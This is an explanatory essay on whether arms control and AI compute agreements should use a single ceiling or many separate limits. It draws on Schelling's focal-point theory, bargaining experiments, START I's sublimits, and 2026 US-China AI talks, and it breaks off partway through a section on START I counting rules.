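# Simple ceilings or many-parameter limits in arms control and AI compute agreements

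## What arms limits count, and why the number of parameters matters

Arms control agreements restrict what each party may build, keep or deploy, and most do so by counting. For about half a century, the United States and Russia (before 1991, the Soviet Union) counted each other's long-range missiles, bombers and warheads. More recently, some researchers have proposed agreements that would count computing power (compute), because building the most capable AI systems requires a great deal of it. In both cases, negotiators have to decide early on how many different things to count.

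A limit on one number is easy to state but also easy to get around, since a party that reaches it can spend more on whatever the limit doesn't cover. Limits on several numbers leave fewer ways around, but each number needs a definition and a way to check it, and both sides have to agree to all of them. Suppose two states promise to own no more than a million AI chips each. Both now have a reason to buy the fastest chips on the market. If the negotiators add a limit on speed, buyers will look for chips with better memory. If they then limit memory too, inspectors who used to count boxes have to find out what is inside them. Whether that third limit is worth having depends partly on how much the better memory would have mattered, which is a technical question, and partly on how much trouble the inspections cause, which is mostly a political one.

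### Ceilings, sublimits and counting rules

A ceiling, or central limit, is a number that a party's total holdings may not exceed. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had a ceiling of 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, one of three central limits described in the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). A sublimit is a lower limit on one category of what the ceiling covers. START I, the 1991 treaty, allowed each side 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. A sublimit restricts the mix of weapons that each party could otherwise choose freely under the ceiling.

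Counting rules fix how many units an object counts as, whatever it actually carries. Under New START, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many. The rule is partly a fudge, but an inspector looking at a parked bomber cannot tell how many weapons its crew would load in a war, so the negotiators settled on a number that anyone could check. As a result, the count can differ from the number of weapons the bombers could carry. Sixty bombers with room for sixteen weapons each would count as 60 warheads but could take off with 960.

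Substitution means shifting effort from what a limit counts to what it does not. The first US-Soviet limits on offensive missiles, in 1972, capped launchers but not warheads, and through the 1970s both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. Good Authority's *Good to Know*, an explainer by political scientists, points out that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts want any extension of the limits to include missiles Russia has developed since, such as the air-launched Kinzhal. Russia may have wanted these weapons anyway, so the gaps do not prove that it built them because the treaty left them out.

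The last two terms describe the drawbacks of adding parameters. The dispute surface of an agreement is the set of definitions, measurements and counting rules that a party could contest. For example, a cap on the number of AI chips "in use" could lead to a dispute over whether chips in a warehouse count. The verification burden is the inspections, data exchange and loss of secrecy needed to check a limit. Under New START, each country could make 18 on-site inspections a year, at some of the other's most sensitive bases. For AI, the loss of secrecy may be a greater burden than the travel for inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that facts as basic as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other things a state wants to hide.

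### Four treaties

| Treaty | Year of signature | Headline limits | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 1979 | 1, with sublimits nested inside it | Never in force |
| START I | 1991 | 2, with sublimits | 1994–2009 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1 | 2003–2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 3 | 2011–2026 |

The third column is a poor guide to how much a treaty requires its parties to count. START I had two headline numbers to New START's three, yet Good Authority describes START I as the largest and most complex arms control treaty in history. Its headline numbers left out most of what the parties had to define and inspect. The last column gives fifteen years for both treaties, but they ended differently. START I expired in 2009 at the end of its first term, although the parties could have extended it by five years at a time. New START had a ten-year term and had already used the one five-year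 extension it allowed. So the matching figures are weak evidence of whether detail helps a treaty survive.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. American and Russian officials have not negotiated a successor since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### What there is to count in AI hardware

People who want to limit AI are drawn to compute because it is physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but training a leading model takes large data centres full of specialised chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The board also argues that compute is easy to quantify, and suggests looking at operations per second, memory, or the connections between devices. This is a fair argument for compute limits, but these are three different quantities, and a chip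 can be strong in one and weak in another.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP/s measure its speed. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become a common yardstick, is rated at roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored in 16 binary digits). Ten thousand H100s running at full rated speed for 100 days would do about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, though real clusters fall well short of their rated speed. A thousand H100s would reach the same total in 1,000 days. A cap on the FLOP that go into one model is therefore separate from a cap on the FLOP/s that a country owns, and a developer could stay within the second but exceed the first by running fewer chips for longer. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global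 Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a cap of the first kind, which would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute.

A chip's speed depends on the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, because shorter numbers take less work to process. Total processing performance, or TPP, adjusts for this by multiplying the speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. For the H100, that gives about 15,800 at either length. US export rules use TPP to decide which chips need a licence.

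A chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches the part that does the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, often limits how fast a finished model answers questions. A model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. To write one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, the chip normally has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H100 can move about 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough to read the model about 48 times, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, and if arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could write about 14,000 tokens a second. Commercial services narrow the gap by answering many users from each pass through memory, but memory bandwidth still limits the speed for each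 user.

Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips can pass data to one another, matters most in training. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so engineers spread the job over thousands. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes its own batch of examples, and then all the chips pool their proposed changes to the model before the next step begins. Suppose each chip has to send 140 gigabytes to do this. That takes 0.14 seconds over a link of 1,000 gigabytes per second and 1.4 seconds over a link of 100. If the arithmetic for each step takes one second, the slower link makes the step about twice as long, even though the chips have the same rated speed. The real penalty is usually smaller, because engineers can compress these exchanges or overlap them with the arithmetic.

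Analysts often add up different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The conversion usually goes by operations per second. Nvidia's H200, the follow-up to the H100, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but moves more data to and from memory, about 4,800 gigabytes a second. A million H200s therefore count as a million H100-equivalents by operations per second, but as 1.43 million by memory bandwidth. The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat inaccurate counting rule, like the rule that counts each bomber as one warhead.

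A composite cap limits several parameters at once. Negotiators can set a separate limit for each parameter, such as arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and require every chip to meet them all, or they can merge the parameters into one index. Suppose an index weights arithmetic and memory bandwidth equally and the H100 scores 1.0. A chip with half the H100's arithmetic and one and a half times its memory bandwidth also scores 1.0, so it passes an index cap of 1.0 but fails a separate memory bandwidth limit set at the H100's level. An index allows such trade-offs and gives the public one figure to follow, but its weights are right only as long as the parameters keep the same relative importance.

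### Where compute diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international agreement caps AI compute. The United States and China now hold talks on AI, but neither has announced a cap as part of them.

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that the first session followed in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two sides agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

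US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him on exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A limit on compute would be much more restrictive than either measure, and ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue comes with no commitment to slow AI development. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent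 says*, 2026).

Even the U.S.-China alert channel has a definition problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public threshold. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House says they agreed to call it "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence. A vague term does little harm in an arrangement to phone each other, but in a cap it would be a source of dispute.

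The existing limits on compute between the United States and China are one-sided. Washington restricts which chips American companies may sell to China, and Bessent said in November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. That same week the Commerce Department extended the rules to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Renting is a form of substitution, since a rule about shipments does not cover a chip that never crosses the border. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had already listed it as a way around checks that rely on tracing hardware. Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. Limits on American sales do not count those chips.

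Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issue appears to be tariffs.

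## The case for a few simple limits: Schelling on focal points

In 1960, before any of the treaties described so far, Thomas Schelling published the best-known argument for keeping limits few and simple. Schelling was an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy for the Kennedy administration and later shared a Nobel prize. He began with the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store.

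In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) considers a husband and wife who lose each other in a store. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she thinks he will go. Their best hope is a place so obvious that each can be sure the other has thought of it too, such as the lost and found. If the store has two of them, the couple again can't be sure where to meet. Schelling calls an obvious meeting place like this a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because it is conspicuous and each expects the other to expect it.

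Schelling tried the idea on a few dozen people, a sample he admitted was unscientific. When he offered them a prize for matching a partner on heads or tails, 36 of 42 chose heads. When he asked them to meet a stranger in New York without saying where or when, a majority picked Grand Central Station, nearly all of them at noon. They were answering from New Haven, which may explain the choice of station. When he asked them to write down the same sum of money as everyone else, 12 of 41 wrote $1,000,000, and all but three wrote a power of ten.

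A focal point has to be unique as well as conspicuous. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one. When Schelling drew many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. An arms limit set by a formula with several adjustable parts has many possible stopping points, like a map full of crossroads. A party may be willing to stop at any of them and still not know which one the other side has in mind.

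### Puzzles with opposed interests

Schelling next gave the partners different preferences. In one puzzle, if both write heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both write tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If they differ, neither gets anything. Of 22 people playing A, 16 wrote heads, and so did 15 of the 22 playing B. The Bs who wrote heads accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to write heads. The effect was fairly modest. Random pairs of these players would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

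A military version worked better. Two commanders each draw a line on a map for their troops to occupy, without consulting each other. The armies fight if the lines overlap, and they fight over any gap between the lines. Most players drew their line along the river. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. The map also had several roads, but only one river.

Schelling's tax puzzle bears most directly on formulas. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 in tax between them. Without talking to each other, each writes down the share he will pay. If the shares add up to $25 or more, each pays what he wrote, and if they fall short, each must pay the full $25. Of the six people Schelling gave the higher income, five wrote $15, and of the ten he gave the lower income, seven wrote $10. Most of them chose the amount they would owe under a flat 10% tax.

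Nothing in the rules makes income a reason to pay more. Schelling notes that the puzzle is logically the same as dividing a $25 refund, and when he asked people to divide $100 with no other information, 36 of 40 claimed exactly half. Mentioning the incomes was enough to move most people from an equal split to one proportional to income. Many respondents might have thought that the richer player should be taxed at a higher rate and pay, say, $17 or $18, but there is no obvious schedule of rates, so they could not expect a partner to choose the same one.

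Schelling then cluttered the puzzle with family size, spending habits and other facts. Most people at both income levels went back to an equal split of $12.50 each.

All of the added facts were relevant to a fair tax. Someone with five children has a better claim to a low bill than someone with none. But it wasn't clear how much each fact should change the shares, or how to weigh it against income. So people ignored all the facts, including income, which had worked well on its own. Negotiators writing a composite cap on chips would face much the same problem, because the right weight for each parameter depends on whether the chips will train models or answer questions. Equal weights are the only ones that stand out, and they have little advantage besides simplicity. If Schelling is right, adding a relevant parameter can leave the parties with a cruder formula than they would have reached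 by counting one thing.

The tax puzzle is thin evidence for this, because the original had only 16 respondents and Schelling gives no counts for the cluttered version. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), describes a related but better-controlled experiment from 1992 by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. Two players could win £10 by pooling four aces, and each had to write down a claim without talking to the other. If the claims came to more than £10, neither got anything. When each player held two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, there were two plausible rules, equal shares or shares in proportion to the aces, and players split between them. Of those with one ace, 48% claimed £5 and 33% claimed the proportional £2.50. Of those with three, 52% claimed £5 and only 12% claimed the proportional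 £7.50. Another 24% claimed £6, apparently as a compromise, which left them with nothing if their partner claimed £5.

So the proportional rule did much worse here than among Schelling's 16 taxpayers. But the result supports his broader point, because many pairs who would almost certainly have agreed with one reasonable principle available failed to agree when there were two.

### When the parties can talk

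Schelling's third step is to argue that something similar happens to diplomats, even though they can ask each other instead of guessing. He observes that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end on something as crude as equal shares or a figure from an earlier, unrelated deal. When the Allied governments were deciding how to fund UNRRA, the relief agency they set up in 1943, they had a great variety of formulas to choose from and settled on a flat 1% of national income. Schelling admits that this was also the American preference.

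Schelling argues that most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides would rather accept than walk away. At any point in that range, at least one side would concede more if pushed hard enough, and the other side knows or suspects this. So neither can hold a position just by insisting on it, because the other has no reason to believe that the retreat will stop there. A retreat can stop at a point that is visibly different from its neighbours. A party that has demanded 60% can fall back to 50% and hold there, but if it falls back to 49%, the other side will assume it will keep conceding and will keep pushing. The party can defend 50% by asking, "If not here, where?", even though its argument that 50% is fair is weak.

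Much of the skill in bargaining therefore goes into setting up the problem. Schelling's examples are whether a committee is told to divide "dues" or "taxes", and whether its staff bring figures on national income or on the balance of payments. In a footnote he adds that a bargainer who can't get the problem framed in his favour can confuse it, by finding several definitions for every term and adding "noise" until nobody can see the obvious answer. He cites his cluttered tax puzzle as evidence that this can work.

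A state that disliked a proposed compute cap could clutter the negotiation without ever opposing the cap. It could ask that the cap also account for memory, interconnect, the age of the chips and the power they draw. Each request would be technically reasonable, and an honest engineer might well make the same ones, so the other side would have trouble telling whether the state was being obstructive. The tactic has a limit, though Schelling doesn't spell it out. When he added clutter to his tax problem, the taxpayers still reached a common answer, but it was equal shares instead of proportional ones. Clutter may therefore be better at getting rid of a particular formula than at preventing an agreement.

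Schelling is more careful about explicit bargaining than people who cite him tend to be. He says the focal points may well change once the parties can talk, and claims only that the main principle of silent bargaining may still be among the important ones.

### Limits that nobody signs

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) applies the argument to arms control. When Schelling wrote it, the United States and the Soviet Union had both, as far as anyone could tell, stopped testing nuclear weapons, although no treaty required it. Each was holding off because it expected the other to resume if it did. Schelling thought this kind of tacit agreement might turn out to be the normal form of arms control, and the great Geneva conferences the exception.

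Parties to a tacit agreement have to convey its limits mostly through their actions, and each tries to infer the rule from the other's behaviour. For that reason, Schelling writes, the limits "must have simplicity". They should rest on differences of kind, and on boundaries and precedents that both sides already recognise, and they shouldn't be too selective about what they cover.

Schelling's example is the test moratorium. Suppose the two countries had each given up only tests of certain sizes, at certain altitudes, in certain places or with certain types of bomb. They would be unlikely to choose the same list. Each would have to infer the other's list from the explosions it could detect, and after a new explosion it couldn't be sure whether the other side had broken its rule or had never had that rule. Under a total moratorium, any explosion would clearly be a violation. Schelling concluded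 that a total halt was much more likely to last. He accepted that a blanket rule affects the two sides unequally and may be a nuisance to both. He even saw an advantage in this, since a rule that comes from the structure of the problem isn't dictated by either side.

This argument is reasoned from first principles, and later events tested it only in part. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, less than three years after the moratorium began. Everyone knew at once that the moratorium was over, which counts somewhat in the simple rule's favor, but simplicity didn't make it last. There was no selective moratorium to compare it with. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a selective treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, and they moved their testing underground. That limit does have the qualities Schelling asked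 for, since it depends on where a test takes place rather than its size, and violations are hard to hide.

It was also written down, and Schelling gives a reason in the same essay why that matters. In formal negotiation, he says, what counts in the end is largely what the parties have put on paper. Even if they haven't had a meeting of minds, they have had "a meeting of words", and if the letter of the agreement is clear, its spirit can stay in some doubt. A tacit understanding depends mostly on its spirit. The strong version of his case for simplicity therefore applies to agreements with no text. It would easily cover an American-Chinese understanding in which each held back from building the largest data centres as long as the other did, but it mostly wouldn't cover a signed compute cap with annexes and inspectors.

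Schelling also worried about detail in signed agreements, for a different reason. It takes close technical analysis to tell whether a given weapon makes war more or less likely, so a ban based on such analysis needs equally fine distinctions, which are hard to negotiate and go out of date. By the time the parties have agreed on which missiles to ban, he says, someone may have found that the ban does harm. But he also thought that a package with more measures would be less lopsided, because the biases tend to cancel out.

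### Differences of kind and differences of degree

Nearly all of Schelling's good examples are limits of zero. The major powers did not use poison gas against each other in Europe in the Second World War, and he doubts that any other rule about gas could have held without talks. Allowing "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the United States used no atomic weapons, and Schelling thinks a limit on their size or targets would have been far harder to keep. In Indochina, Washington sent equipment to the French but no people. He doesn't think it could have sent a few soldiers and convinced anyone that there would be no more.

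By contrast, the New START ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads differs from 1,540 or 1,600 only in degree. No natural feature like a river or coastline marks it, and it isn't even the roundest number nearby. Before the treaty was signed, 1,550 had very little of what Schelling means by a focal point, although it applied equally to both sides. Once the treaty was in force, the number also had precedent, which Schelling treats as surprisingly powerful even where it is logically irrelevant. Precedent can make a number focal, but only after the parties have agreed on it.

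The compute thresholds lawmakers have chosen look like the answers to Schelling's money question. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Powers of ten are easy to converge on. Lawmakers may also have chosen them simply because nobody knows to within a factor of ten where the danger starts, so a round number is as good as any other.

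The difference between kind and degree also makes it harder to use Schelling to defend a single ceiling against several. By his test, a ban on one narrow thing is a better candidate for a focal point than a ceiling on everything. Three separate bans could each be clearer than one numerical ceiling, as long as both sides could see the line each ban drew.

### What the laboratory experiments found

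Schelling tried his puzzles informally, with small stakes and friendly respondents. Economists have since tested them in controlled experiments and found weaker support for focal points, at least where the players want different things.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked pairs of people to choose X or Y without communicating and paid them only if they matched. In the baseline, each player earned $5 for a match, and the label X was a decent focal point. In the other games, one player earned slightly or considerably more if both chose X, and the other earned more if both chose Y. Isoni and colleagues report the results in their review.

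| Payment for a match | Players choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 for one, $5 for the other | 52% | 38% |
| $6 for one, $5 for the other | 48% | 46% |
| $10 for one, $5 for the other | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to push players' coordination rate below the 50% they could have got by tossing coins. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more. When it was $5.10, the players X favored chose it less often than the players it disadvantaged. One explanation in the paper is that each player tries to stay a step ahead of a partner who reasons less far, which fails when the partner does the same. Whatever the cause, the result counts against Schelling's claim that the disadvantaged side will go along because it sees that it must.

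Other experiments support Schelling more. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) replaced the X and Y with something more like a real division of property. Two players sat at opposite sides of a grid on a screen, with valuable discs between them, and each privately claimed discs. If both claimed the same one, neither got anything. In some games each disc lay near one player, which suggested who should take what, although position had no effect on a disc's value. With discs worth 6 and 5, players could expect to earn 65% of the available money when the positions gave them a hint and 49% when they didn't. With discs worth 8 and 3, the figures were 51% and 46%. With 10 and 1, the hint made no significant difference. So people do use a conspicuous division even when it favours one of them, but less as the division becomes more unequal.

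Treaty negotiation is closer to an experiment in which people can bargain. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) kept the discs but let players negotiate for 90 seconds. Each player saw the other's claims as they changed and could tick a box to accept. Schelling argued that focal points should still matter when people bargain under a deadline. The last moment before the deadline is in effect a silent game, so a player who expects that game to end at the focal point has no reason to accept less beforehand.

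Across 30 games, the players instead tended to share out all the discs and make the shares as equal as they could, wherever the discs lay. In one game the positions suggested £3 for one player and £7 for the other, but the discs could also be split £5 each, and players generally reached that type of division. The positions mattered only when an equal division was impossible. If the discs came to £11 and someone had to get £6, the positions often decided who. Schelling was right that incidental details can affect who wins, but in explicit bargaining they seem to work mostly as tie-breakers.

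These are one-off games for a few pounds, so it would be a mistake to apply their results directly to treaties. Some of the obvious objections do have partial answers. Isoni and colleagues report that tripling the payments in matching games with opposed interests didn't strengthen focal points, so larger stakes may not strengthen them either. They also report that teams of two found the focal option more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging for delegations.

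If people who can talk are drawn to equality, extra parameters may cause trouble by leaving the parties unsure what to equalise. Alvin Roth and several co-authors studied this around 1980, in games that the same review describes. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning his own prize. The two prizes could differ in size. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, an equal split of the tickets would be 50 each, but equal expected winnings would require 20 tickets for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other. When the player with the smaller prize knew only his own, agreements clustered around 50 each. When he knew both, they moved towards equal expected winnings.

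Chips could easily go the same way. Equal numbers of chips look fair until the side with the worse chips learns how much worse they are. It then has grounds to ask for equal performance, but it has to say which kind of performance. A treaty that counts only chips is easier to agree on partly because it avoids that question, and it would be rash to expect that to last.

Isoni's *The pizza night game* suggests that coordination is likely to be hardest when each player prefers a different outcome. The experiment compares games of that kind with games in which one player does better than the other whichever outcome they reach, as when a couple chooses between two pizza places and she likes pizza more than he does. When a label pointed to one of the options, unequal payoffs did little harm to coordination, but opposed preferences did a lot. A state might therefore tolerate a cap that leaves its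 rival ahead under every formula on offer, yet fight hard over a choice between formulas that favour different sides, which is what choosing the weights in a composite index involves.

### Schelling's complaint of 1985

Twenty-five years after the book, Schelling wrote an article criticizing what arms control had become, and his reasons make it awkward to cite him in support of simple ceilings. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, quotes the article at length in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Schelling objected to "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". He found most proposals on offensive weapons mindless, and he said nobody ever gave a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, apart from saving money. He wanted any limits to steer both sides towards weapons that could survive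 an attack and retaliate but were no use for striking first.

Schelling made an exception for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which both sides gave up nearly all defences against long-range missiles. He called it the high point and the end point of successful arms control. The treaty fits his 1960 argument well, because the difference between having almost no defences and having many is close to a difference of kind. Cameron (2020), a historian's essay on the period, notes that the agreement on offensive missiles from the same year also suited Schelling's view. Although it was numerical, it froze the two sides roughly where they stood. The status quo gives a freeze a natural stopping place, which a target figure lacks.

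The history after 1972 supports his complaint about numbers. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a historian's reassessment of Schelling, describes how both superpowers accepted the numerical limits and then began a more expensive race in quality. The United States invested in accuracy, stealth, mobility and speed, with the MX missile, the Trident D-5 submarine missile, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. This large-scale substitution arguably made the balance more dangerous than extra launchers would have. Both sides kept to a single count, but it did not restrain what Schelling cared about.

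But Schelling himself had doubted, in his 1960 essay, that the limit he wanted could be written. He thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult, perhaps impossible" to negotiate a detailed understanding of which weapons were stabilising, and he noted that few weapons are clearly stabilising or destabilising. Gavin offers an example from the late 1970s. American negotiators had suggested that mobile missiles were good for stability because they were harder to destroy. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, and its officials could fairly say that it met the American criteria. NATO governments saw it as a threat, which led to the last great crisis of the Cold War. Gavin adds that strategists never agreed on a definition of stability, which would make it hard to write into a treaty.

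Schelling wanted limits that were simple enough for rivals to recognise and that addressed the features of weapons that make war more likely. These two demands are hard to satisfy together. Sometimes one rule does both, as with missile defences. More often a simple numerical limit leaves out the features that matter, and covering them requires written definitions. Anyone drafting a compute cap faces the same choice between a simple number and a more complicated rule that covers what matters.

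Gavin would go further and say that the form of the limits is secondary. He points out that Washington and Moscow reached their most important understanding in Europe in 1963, over Berlin and West German nuclear weapons, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear forces and the balance was far from stable. Relations fell apart in the 1970s, after the arms agreements. He argues that political accommodation has to come before limits on technology can do much good. He seems right that arms limits don't make rivals friendly, but his argument applies less to how two rivals should write a limit they already want, where the number of parameters still matters.

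Krepon largely agrees with Schelling about the danger of weapons built to destroy other weapons, but he defends counting weapons. In Arms Control Wonk, he calls numbers the "temperature gauge" for nuclear dangers, since they let outsiders see whether the danger between two countries is rising or falling. Almost anyone can see that 1,550 is less than 6,000, while very few people can judge whether a missile is stabilising. A government that answers to a legislature or to allies may need a limit they can easily understand more than one Schelling would have preferred.

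## The case for many separate limits: START I

START I's negotiators shared Schelling's worry about which weapons each side kept, but they addressed it by adding limits. The 1972 SALT I agreement had capped launchers but not warheads, partly because launchers were what each side could monitor (Congressional Research Service, 1982). After nine years of intermittent talks, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991, with seven numerical limits.

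All seven limits are in Article II of the treaty, which is reprinted in *START I Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, lists what each side had in September 1990, as counted under the treaty's rules. An ICBM is a land-based missile with intercontinental range.

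| What the treaty limited | Limit | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Accountable warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | Under the limit | Under the limit |
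| Throw-weight of ballistic missiles (tonnes) | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

### What each limit was there to stop

If START I had capped only delivery vehicles, at 1,600, a side could in theory have deployed 16,000 warheads, more than either had, because the largest missiles carried ten each. Nobody was planning that, but SALT I had left the same gap.

A ceiling of 6,000 warheads closes that gap, but a side could still put all 6,000 on 600 heavy ICBMs, the weapons that worried Washington most. NTI's *START I* defines a heavy ICBM as one that weighs more than 106 tonnes at launch or can throw more than 4,350 kilograms towards a target. Only the Soviet SS-18 met that definition. One SS-18 with ten accurate warheads could destroy several missiles in their silos, so the side that fired first would destroy more missiles than it used, and in a crisis both sides would have a reason to fire early. At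 two warheads per silo, the 308 SS-18s carried enough warheads to attack 1,540 silos, and the United States had about 1,000.

The limit of 154 heavy ICBMs halved that force, leaving enough warheads to attack 770 silos. The Soviet Union had other missiles that could have covered the rest, so the cut made a first strike harder without ruling it out. The sublimit of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles had a similar effect, because a side that wanted its full 6,000 had to put at least 1,100 of them on bombers. Thomson (1992), a physicist who had retired from Los Alamos, explains in *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* that the limits were meant to favour bombers, which could retaliate but were too slow to be much use in a surprise attack. Schelling had asked for something close to this in 1985.

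Mobile missiles are hard to destroy, which by Schelling's test makes them good weapons to have, but they are also hard to count. A satellite can find a silo in the same place every week, while a launcher on a truck or train could be anywhere. So the treaty capped the warheads on mobile ICBMs at 1,100 and also limited where the launchers could be kept. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. They could leave for routine movements but had to stay inside a wider deployment area, which could be nearly as large as Greece. Neither side was over the 1,100 limit when the treaty was signed, so the limit prevented growth beyond that number but required no cuts.

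Throw-weight is the least intuitive of the seven. It is roughly the useful load that a missile's main engines can send towards a target, which includes the warheads, the small final stage that aims and releases them, and whatever fuel that stage still has when the first warhead comes off. A cap on warheads alone doesn't limit throw-weight, so a side could take warheads off its missiles to meet the cap, keep the missiles, and put the warheads back in a crisis, which arms controllers call breakout. Reischauer (1991), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate that the Soviet Union's large missiles carried this risk because it could add warheads to them quickly.

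The Americans cared about throw-weight because in 1990 Soviet missiles had about 700 kilograms of it for every warhead the treaty counted on them, while American missiles had about 290. Some of the gap came from heavier Soviet warheads and less efficient designs, but some of it was room for more warheads. The cap of 3,600 tonnes cut Soviet throw-weight by 46%, almost the same as the 48% cut in Soviet missile warheads, so the spare room per warhead barely changed. But it made the Soviet Union give up lifting power along with the warheads.

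One of the seven limits, the cap of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs, was redundant. The treaty counted every SS-18 as ten warheads, barred both sides from changing that figure, and banned new types of heavy missile, so the limit of 154 heavy ICBMs already capped their warheads at 1,540. The warhead sublimit had been part of a 1987 summit deal and stayed in the treaty. It gave inspectors nothing extra to check, which is a reason not to judge a treaty's burden by the number of limits in it.

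Four of the seven limits constrained only the Soviet Union. The United States had no heavy missiles, was 1,200 tonnes under the throw-weight cap, and decided soon after signing not to deploy mobile ICBMs. The Soviet Union had wanted a sublimit on submarine warheads, which made up most of the American missile force, but by Thomson's account it dropped the idea when the Americans dropped a sublimit on all ICBM warheads. So the final list partly reflects an analysis of which weapons were dangerous and partly reflects what each side managed to get. The case for detailed limits is good for heavy missiles and throw-weight, where a simpler treaty would have left an obvious way to keep a first-strike force, but it is weaker for the list as a whole.

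### The counting rules

A satellite can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, so the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. According to the government commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site, a "warhead" in START I is a unit of account, not a physical object. For the types that existed in 1991, the two sides agreed on a figure. For a new type, the figure was the largest number of reentry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) that its owner had ever put on it in a flight test.

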